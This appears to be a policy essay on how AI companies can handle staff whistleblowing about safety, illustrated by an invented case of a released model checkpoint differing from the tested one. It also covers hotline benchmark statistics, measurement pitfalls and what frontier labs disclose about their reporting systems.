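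Congress has raised the same problem. In 1975 a House committee demanded a message by Thomas Boyatt, a diplomat who had criticised American policy before Turkey's invasion of Cyprus. Henry Kissinger, the Secretary of State, gave the committee a document that mixed Boyatt's text with other material to disguise it. This hid the author but spoiled the evidence. When Congress asked for the Syria message four decades later, the department reportedly used a much better solution, removing the 51 names and handing over the text. In 2023 the department agreed to let members of a House committee see a July 2021 message thought to have warned that the Afghan government could fall. The American Conservative's *Blinken's Breach of Faith* objected that diplomats would write less freely if they expected politicians to read their messages.

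The channel also depends on who runs the Policy Planning Staff. The Foreign Service Journal's *Honoring Excellence and Constructive Dissent* (2026) describes how a group of foreign service officers used the channel in March 2025 to oppose the dismantling of USAID, the government's foreign aid agency. By October 2026 Jeremy Lewin, who had played a key role in dismantling USAID, headed the Policy Planning Staff. He lost the post that month, according to Hindustan Times' *State Department legal adviser latest among high-level departures*. Anyone who sent a message about USAID while he held the post would have been asking him to reconsider his own work.

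### What an outside expert can add

Before starting this process, an employee who wants to know whether her worry is reasonable could ask an independent expert through AIWI's Third Opinion service. AIWI says the experts are "jointly selected", so she has some say in who answers. She must not reveal confidential information, so she has to phrase her concern as a general question.

She can't write that her company tested checkpoint 41 and released 44, but she can ask how much a few weeks of further training might change a model's score on a test of biological knowledge. An expert might answer that training on conversational tone would probably change the score little, while training on scientific papers could raise it a lot. That wouldn't settle her case, but she would know to find out what the extra training consisted of.

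The expert's answer is only as reliable as the facts the reporter provides. If she doesn't know that the company filters out most questions about pathogens, the expert will overestimate the danger. She may also describe the facts in a way that favours her own view, and the company has no chance to correct her. A second expert who agrees adds little if both relied on the same description. The company should therefore treat such an opinion as a good reason to look at the records, but not as corroboration.

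A general question can also reveal more than she intends. If only one company has just released a model after a few weeks of late training, an expert may guess which company she means. She has to judge for herself what counts as confidential, and a lawyer can help with that before she sends anything.

### From day 0 to day 90

Suppose the company has released checkpoint 44 to a few hundred business customers and plans to open it to the public on day 14. The employee is a safety tester in California, covered by SB 53, who sends her report through an anonymous mailbox. The table combines the legal deadlines with OpenAI's and, where neither applies, uses proposals based on the American agencies' procedures.

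| Day | Step | Where the deadline comes from |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Channel staff stop the automatic deletion of logs | Proposal |
| 2 | They acknowledge the report | Company policy: OpenAI aims for two business days in misconduct cases |
| 3 | An investigator compares the test and release records | Proposal |
| 5 | A named executive decides whether to restrict or postpone the launch | Proposal |
| 10 | A panel of three agrees on the issues with the reporter | Proposal |
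| 24 | The panel reports | Proposal |
| 30 | The reporter receives an update | Law: SB 53 requires one every month |
| 30 | The reporter receives a written decision | Proposal |
| 51 | Last day to appeal | Proposal: three weeks, as at the NRC |
| 60 | Second update | Law: SB 53 |
| 72 | Decision on the appeal | Proposal |
| 90 | Third update, if the case is still open | Law: SB 53 |

The company's quarterly report to its officers and directors under SB 53 would also be due by about day 90. If the employee worked in Dublin and the EU directive covered her report, the company would have to give her feedback shortly after that. Neither law requires an expert panel, an appeal or a decision about the launch, the steps most likely to affect whether the model is safe.

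On day 3 the investigator confirms that the versions differ. The launch is eleven days away, so the company can't wait for a panel. NASA has a useful rule for this. According to POGO, the agency usually puts a contested decision on hold, but a manager may go ahead if he acknowledges the disagreement and accepts responsibility for the risk. In the invented case, the executive could launch on time, launch with all questions about pathogens blocked, or postpone. He postpones until day 31 and orders the new test. If he had gone ahead, he would have signed a record that the board could read.

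The new score of 42 arrives on day 12. The panel has an engineer from another team, an outside biosecurity specialist, and someone the reporter suggested through the mailbox. The reporter should suggest several names, because a single unusual choice might identify her. Two members recommend launching with extra monitoring, and the third wants to wait for a longer test. The panel's report sets out the facts they agree on, each side's reasons, and what evidence would change their minds. NASA similarly asks people in a dispute to write one joint document.

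The executive follows the majority and gives his reasons in writing. To reject the panel's advice, he would have needed a director's approval, as at the Department of Energy. An appeal would go to a board committee that had no part in approving the release. The committee would consider only whether the executive overlooked a fact, misread the panel's report or failed to answer its strongest objection.

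A company won't, and shouldn't, delay every launch for a month because somebody objects. Most concerns would end by day 3, when the records show that the reporter was mistaken or the team fixes a simple error. The panel is for the few cases where the facts support the reporter and the possible harm is severe.

### Writing the reply

A reply such as "We have reviewed your concern and closed it" gives the reporter nothing she can check or appeal. But a full account could expose unpublished test results and the people involved, such as an engineer who loaded the wrong checkpoint, others who reported the same problem, and colleagues who gave evidence. The channel's staff may also be unsure whether the reporter is an employee, and a competitor could submit a guess to see whether the company confirms it.

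The company can avoid much of this by publishing its corrected safety document on the day it replies. The reply can then refer to the new score without being the first to reveal it. It might read:

> You correctly reported that we tested an earlier version of the model than the one we released. We have tested the released version, and today we published the result in a corrected safety document. The score is below the level at which our framework requires stronger safeguards. The main argument against a public launch was that the test is short, so the true score may be higher. We decided to launch because a filter blocks most dangerous requests, and we will finish a longer test by 1 September. You can appeal through this mailbox for the next three weeks. We can't discuss any individual.

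This reply answers her claim, gives the best argument on her side and explains why the panel rejected it, without naming anyone. The NRC asks people who file an objection to use job titles instead of names, but that would not be enough here, because in a team of twelve a title may identify one person. The reply should also leave out how the panel voted if other staff know who was on the panel.

She may ask whether the company disciplined anyone. OpenAI promises to be as open about the outcome of misconduct cases as privacy and the law allow. The staff can tell her what has changed in the testing process, such as a new check that compares the two versions before each release, without saying what happened to the person who made the mistake. The company should also tell her when it has finished the longer test. The Foreign Service Journal (2022) reported that the Secretary of State at the time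 asked for updates on any action the department had promised a dissenter. Unless someone asks, a promise to run another test in September is easy to forget.

### When to go outside

Transformer reports that most whistleblowers go to the press only after raising their concerns informally and then trying an official channel without success. An employee who wants to tell a public authority doesn't have to try internal channels first. OpenAI allows its staff to report to one at any time without telling the company first, and NRC employees have the right to go to the inspector general or Congress whether or not they use the agency's own procedure.

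In the invented case, she would have good reason to contact the California Attorney General on day 5 if the company had refused to check the records or had started deleting them. A public statement is riskier, because SB 53 does not protect disclosures to journalists. European law protects some public disclosures. According to the EU appendix to OpenAI's policy, these may include cases where people reasonably believe that reporting to an authority would expose them to retaliation, or that someone may hide or destroy the evidence.

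Her position is harder if the company has done everything in the timetable and she has lost her appeal. The company has corrected the document, so there may be no continuing violation to report. She would have to argue that a 1-in-20 chance of crossing the company's own line is a "specific and substantial danger", and no court seems to have ruled on anything like it. She may still think the public should know. Boyatt faced a similar choice over Cyprus and kept his dissent inside the State Department because he thought leaking it would turn managers against later dissenters. After he retired, he wrote that he had been "haunted by that decision since".

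## Judging whether the channel works

Handling one report well doesn't show that a company's channel works, because the company sees only the reports that staff chose to send. It also needs to estimate how many problems staff noticed but didn't report. No single measure gives that number, and each of the usual ones can improve while the channel gets worse.

### Benchmarks from a hotline supplier

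NAVEX's *Whistleblowing & Incident Management Benchmark Report 2026* has the largest set of comparison figures, covering 2.37 million reports from 4,052 organisations in 2025. The first four rows of the table give the median organisation's figure, and the last two are calculated from all the organisations' reports pooled together.

| Measure | What it counts | Figure for 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Reports per 100 employees | A year's reports, divided by the number of staff and multiplied by 100 | 1.65 |
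| Anonymous share | Reports without a name, as a share of all reports | 55% |
| Substantiation rate | Reports that investigators found wholly or partly correct, as a share of those they could decide | 44% overall, 50% for named reports, 34% for anonymous ones |
| Time to closure | Calendar days between receiving a report and closing it | 28 |
| Staff awareness | Staff who know the channel exists and how to use it | None given |
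| Retaliation after reporting | Reporters who suffer for having reported | Investigators substantiated 16% of complaints about retaliation |
| Changes made as a result | What the company did after a substantiated report | A policy change in 7.1% of cases, no action in 13.7% |

NAVEX sells hotlines, so it has an interest in presenting them as busy and useful. Its customers are also not a random sample of employers. About 82% of the reports come from North America, and retail and health care top its list of industries.

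NAVEX also leaves out organisations that received fewer than ten reports in the year. This makes reporting rates at small organisations look higher than they are, because a company with 500 staff is included only if it received at least 2 reports per 100 employees. That probably helps explain why the median for organisations with fewer than 2,500 employees is 3.27 reports per 100, about twice the overall figure.

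At the median rate, an AI company with 3,000 staff would receive about 50 reports a year, few of them about dangerous models. NAVEX's closest category, product quality and safety, made up 0.69% of all reports, or about one every three years at a company this size. An AI lab should expect more than that because many of its employees test models, but nobody seems to have published a benchmark for safety concerns. A lab should at least count safety reports separately, since complaints about pay and rude managers could keep the total at 50 even if nobody reported a safety problem.

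### How a good figure can mislead

The number of reports depends heavily on which sources a company counts. Organisations that record concerns from every source, including emails and conversations with managers, had a median of 2.36 reports per 100 employees, compared with 1.06 for those that count only web forms and telephone calls.

The anonymous share also depends on whether the company records concerns raised with managers, because hardly anyone is anonymous in those conversations. A falling share may mean that more people feel safe enough to sign, or that frightened people have stopped reporting. The company should therefore look at the numbers of named and anonymous reports as well as the percentage. Suppose it receives 30 named and 30 anonymous reports one year, then 30 named and 10 anonymous the next. The anonymous share falls from 50% to 25%, but no more people are signing.

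NAVEX also measures how often anonymous reporters return to the system after sending a report. The median rose from 26% in 2024 to 31% in 2025. If an AI company did no better, more than two thirds of its anonymous reporters would never see the investigator's questions.

The substantiation rate leaves out cases that investigators closed for lack of information. If a company receives 20 anonymous reports, confirms 4, rejects 6 and closes the other 10 as too vague, its rate is 40%, though it confirmed only 20% of the reports. The company could raise the rate by moving doubtful cases into the "too vague" category. A very high rate can also be a bad sign, because it may mean people report only when they are certain.

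Investigators substantiate anonymous reports less often than named ones, which fits the assumption behind the earlier calculation of true and false reports. But the gap of 16 percentage points doesn't measure how honest anonymous reporters are, because named reporters are easier to question and people tend to withhold their names when reporting things that are hard to prove. Only 8% of reports about data privacy were anonymous, and investigators substantiated 74% of all reports on that subject. For discrimination, the figures were 40% and 32%. Some of the gap therefore probably comes from differences in what the reports were about.

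A company can easily improve its time to closure by closing cases too early. NAVEX warns that many cases closed on the day they arrive are still under investigation in another department. The measure also leaves out open cases, so a company can have a median of 28 days while a serious report has been waiting for a year. It should publish the age of its oldest open case alongside the median. In the invented case, the employee's report about the wrong model version needs an answer before the public launch on day 14, so closing it in 28 days would be too late.

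The number of retaliation complaints is a poor measure of how much retaliation occurs, as NAVEX also notes, because an employee who suffered for her first report may not risk a second. The low substantiation rate for these complaints could mean that most were mistaken, or that it is hard to prove why a manager stopped inviting someone to meetings.

A better method is to compare how known reporters and similar colleagues fare over the next year. There will usually be too few reporters to draw firm conclusions. If 15% of staff leave each year, there is about an 18% chance that at least three out of ten reporters will leave even if reporting has no effect. The comparison also requires a list of reporters, which an outside body should hold, and it can't cover people who stayed anonymous.

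The changes that reports lead to are the measure closest to the channel's purpose, but a company can count trivial changes or ones it had already planned. For each report, it should record what it would have done without the report and check six months later whether the change is still in place. It should include reports that turned out to be wrong, because they can still lead to improvements. For example, the employee might have misread a confusing version label, which the evaluation team then fixed.

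### Busy hotlines and later lawsuits

If people report more when they trust the channel, companies with busy hotlines might catch problems early and get into less trouble later. Stubben and Welch (2020) examined this in *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*, using NAVEX's records of nearly two million reports at more than 1,000 publicly traded American companies. They couldn't read the reports or see who had made them. In regressions that accounted for other measured differences between companies, those with more internal reports later had fewer and smaller government fines and material lawsuits.

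*Internal Whistleblowing's Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements*, the two researchers' 2018 post on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, gives the size of the effect in an earlier version of the study. They compared companies whose use of the system differed by one standard deviation, a measure of how widely companies vary. The heavier user had 3.9% fewer pending lawsuits the following year and paid 8.9% less in settlements. Over three years, the differences were 6.9% and 20.4%. The study found no evidence that heavier users were reported to regulators more often.

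This is good evidence against the idea that a busy hotline simply indicates a company with many problems, since such a company should face more lawsuits. It is much weaker evidence that the hotline prevented lawsuits, because a well-run company may both encourage reports and give people fewer reasons to sue. The heavier users in the study were also more profitable, and companies with weaker corporate governance used their systems less. Even the supplier's own *Strength in Numbers* (NAVEX Global, 2018) suggests that well-run, profitable companies may simply encourage reporting.

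The influence could also run in the other direction. Stubben and Welch mention that managers may see a reporting system as creating records that a court could demand. A company that expects to be in court therefore has a reason to discourage use of its hotline. American law has required public companies to have such systems since 2002, so the study compares busy channels with quiet ones and can't show what happens when a company sets up its first channel.

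An AI company could get better evidence from an experiment. It could give a random half of its teams training about the channel this quarter, train the other half six months later, and have auditors count faults in each group in the meantime, such as mismatched version numbers and missing test records. These faults may be common enough to compare between the groups, but catastrophes are probably too rare.

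### A year with no reports

Suppose a company expects two safety reports a year. The chance of receiving one on any given day is about 2 in 365. If reports arrive independently, the chance of receiving none all year is (1 − 2/365)³⁶⁵, or about 13.5%. For a company that expects λ reports, the chance of receiving none is close to e^(−λ), where e is about 2.718.

A company that expects two reports a year should get none about one year in seven, even if nothing is wrong. If a company expects thirty, the chance of a year with no reports is about one in ten trillion. If that happens, its directors should assume that the link is broken, that staff don't know about the channel, or that something has frightened them.

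A year without reports is still informative for the company that expects two a year. If the directors initially think there is a 10% chance that the channel has failed completely, so that no reports would arrive whatever happened, one year without reports should raise their estimate to 45%, and a second to 86%.

These figures depend on the expected number of reports, which is the number of problems that staff notice multiplied by the chance that somebody reports each one. A company whose staff notice four problems a year and report half of them should expect two reports. A company whose staff notice twenty and report a tenth should also expect two. The first company misses two problems a year and the second misses eighteen, but their hotline figures look the same.

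To tell these companies apart, someone has to estimate the number of problems without using the channel, for example by auditing test records at random. If auditors find ten faults that staff knew about, and staff had reported two of them, the reporting rate is roughly 20%. With only ten faults, the true rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 56%, but even that estimate might worry a board that had taken a year with few reports as a good sign.

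ASIC (2025), a review by Australia's corporate regulator, found that companies with more mature whistleblowing practices generally received more reports per employee. This fits the view that a lack of reports is often due to poor whistleblowing arrangements, though companies with mature practices may also differ in other ways.

### Test reports and staff surveys

A company can check whether the channel works by sending a test report through it. A director asks someone outside the compliance team to submit a fictional concern through the anonymous mailbox, then records how long staff take to acknowledge it, whether their questions reach the sender, and who sees the report. To test the investigation too, the company can create a dummy model with two checkpoints, plant a mismatch in its records, and see whether the investigator finds it.

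The test should not accuse a real person, and the director should stop it before it delays work on a genuine case. The channel's staff should know that the company runs tests, but not when. They must treat every message as real until the director tells them otherwise, because the worst outcome would be to dismiss a true report as a drill.

A channel that fails a quarter of the time would still pass ten tests in a row about 6% of the time, so ten successful tests don't rule out a high failure rate. Even a perfect record doesn't show whether a frightened employee would use the channel, because the person sending a test report has nothing to fear.

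A staff survey can help with that. It should ask about specific knowledge and behaviour as well as trust:

- Who receives a report about a senior executive?
- Did you notice a safety problem in the past year?
- If so, whom did you tell?
- If you told nobody, why not?

The second and third questions give the company a rough estimate of its reporting rate. For questions about pressure or retaliation, it can deliberately garble the answers, a method that worked in the Bangladeshi factories.

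People who distrust the company may also distrust its survey and not reply. If 1,200 of 3,000 staff reply and 80% of them trust the channel, the company knows only that 960 people do. The true share could be anywhere from 32% to 92%, depending on how many of the other 1,800 trust it. An outside body should run the survey, and the company should publish the response rate with the result.

ASIC found that 58% of the companies it reviewed had not asked employees in the previous year for their views on the whistleblower programme or speak-up culture.

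### What the AI labs disclose

AIWI launched its Publish Your Policies campaign in July 2025, with more than 35 signatories. AIWI's *AI Companies*, the campaign's main page, sets out two levels of transparency. A company reaches Level 1 by publishing its whistleblowing policy, including who may report, who investigates and how it protects reporters. It reaches Level 2 by publishing evidence of how the system performs, such as:

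- the number of reports it received and resolved, and what it changed;
- complaints of retaliation, and the share of reporters who later left;
- how satisfied reporters were, and how often they appealed;
- the anonymous share over time;
- surveys of staff awareness and trust;
- regular reviews of the system, ideally by an outside auditor.

These levels measure openness, not quality. A company could reach Level 2 by publishing figures that show its channel is failing.

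When AIWI rated OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and Mistral, none reached Level 2 and only OpenAI reached Level 1. Anthropic published its partial policy in December 2025 and, according to AIWI, was the first frontier AI company to commit publicly to monitoring its reporting system, through "ongoing monitoring, and both internal and external reviews". AIWI had no details of what Anthropic measures, and a commitment to monitor the system does not oblige Anthropic to publish the results.

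AIWI adds that Anthropic had earlier shared some information about use of its system informally, during a review of its Responsible Scaling Policy with METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. A regular public count of reports would be more useful, and Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), the first under the third version of that policy, would be a natural place for it. The report's table of contents lists sections on sabotage, weapons and security controls, but none on staff reports of breaches. The company must already be counting such reports, since its board is due quarterly updates on them.

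Companies in other industries publish more. AIWI cites a 2024 study of 70 Dutch companies, 54% of which published statistics about whistleblowing cases, mostly in their annual reports.

Little evidence exists about what AI staff think of their channels. AIWI reports from interviews that a large share of current and former insiders did not know or understand their company's system, but it gives no percentage. One respondent to its anonymous survey wrote that "it feels uncomfortable to inquire" about the procedures. Another expected "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation like termination". At least one former insider said that managers automatically learned which employees had taken whistleblowing training. A company can easily fix that by making the training compulsory.

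AIWI and Coventry University have designed a larger survey for staff at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta. It covers awareness, barriers to speaking up and the channels people use. AIWI promises a report, but no results seem to be public yet. AIWI also says it will not compare or rank companies, so the results may not show whether any particular lab's channel works.

The survey faces the same problem as an anonymous hotline, because AIWI has to confirm that respondents work at the labs without learning who they are. AIWI plans to recruit through trusted routes, ask trivial questions that only insiders could answer, and remove contradictory responses. It also plans to monitor metadata on how people complete the survey, although on the same page it promises "no metadata collection". AIWI may mean only that it won't record anything identifying, but employees who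 worry about surveillance will want that explained before they take part.

### Publishing figures without exposing reporters

Companies can reasonably object that the figures published at Level 2 could identify someone. Suppose an AI start-up with 60 staff publishes that it received one report about model testing between April and June, and that the report was correct. If five people test its models, everyone at the company has five suspects, and a manager who remembers an argument in May may suspect just one of them.

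Combining figures reduces this risk. The start-up could publish one total for all subjects over three years. It could also give a range, such as "fewer than five", but then readers couldn't distinguish a channel with no reports from one with four, which is the difference they most need to see. Several labs could instead give their figures to an outside body that publishes only the total. That would protect reporters better, but it would also conceal a failing channel at any one lab. And if all but one of the labs published their own figures, anyone could subtract them from the total to find the remaining lab's figure.

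Delaying publication by a year also helps protect confidentiality, because by then the company has usually corrected the problem and some of the people involved have changed teams. But the lab may also have released several more models, so the figures would come too late for anyone deciding whether to trust its current safety tests. I would delay publishing the number of reports and publish anything that doesn't depend on an individual case sooner.

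An outside auditor can examine the details the company can't safely publish. The auditor should choose which files to read, including cases the company closed for lack of information, and write to reporters through the mailbox to ask how the company treated them. The auditor's public statement could be as short as "The company answered every report within 30 days, but closed two without checking the records." The company would pay the auditor, as it would an ombudsperson, so the contract should let the auditor publish the statement without the company's approval.

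Even the smallest company can safely publish the results of test reports, because the reporter is fictional. It can also safely publish most answers from a survey of the whole staff, as long as it doesn't break them down by team. A start-up with 60 employees could publish this year that its staff acknowledged nine of ten test reports within two days, and that 41 of 52 survey respondents knew how to reach a director.
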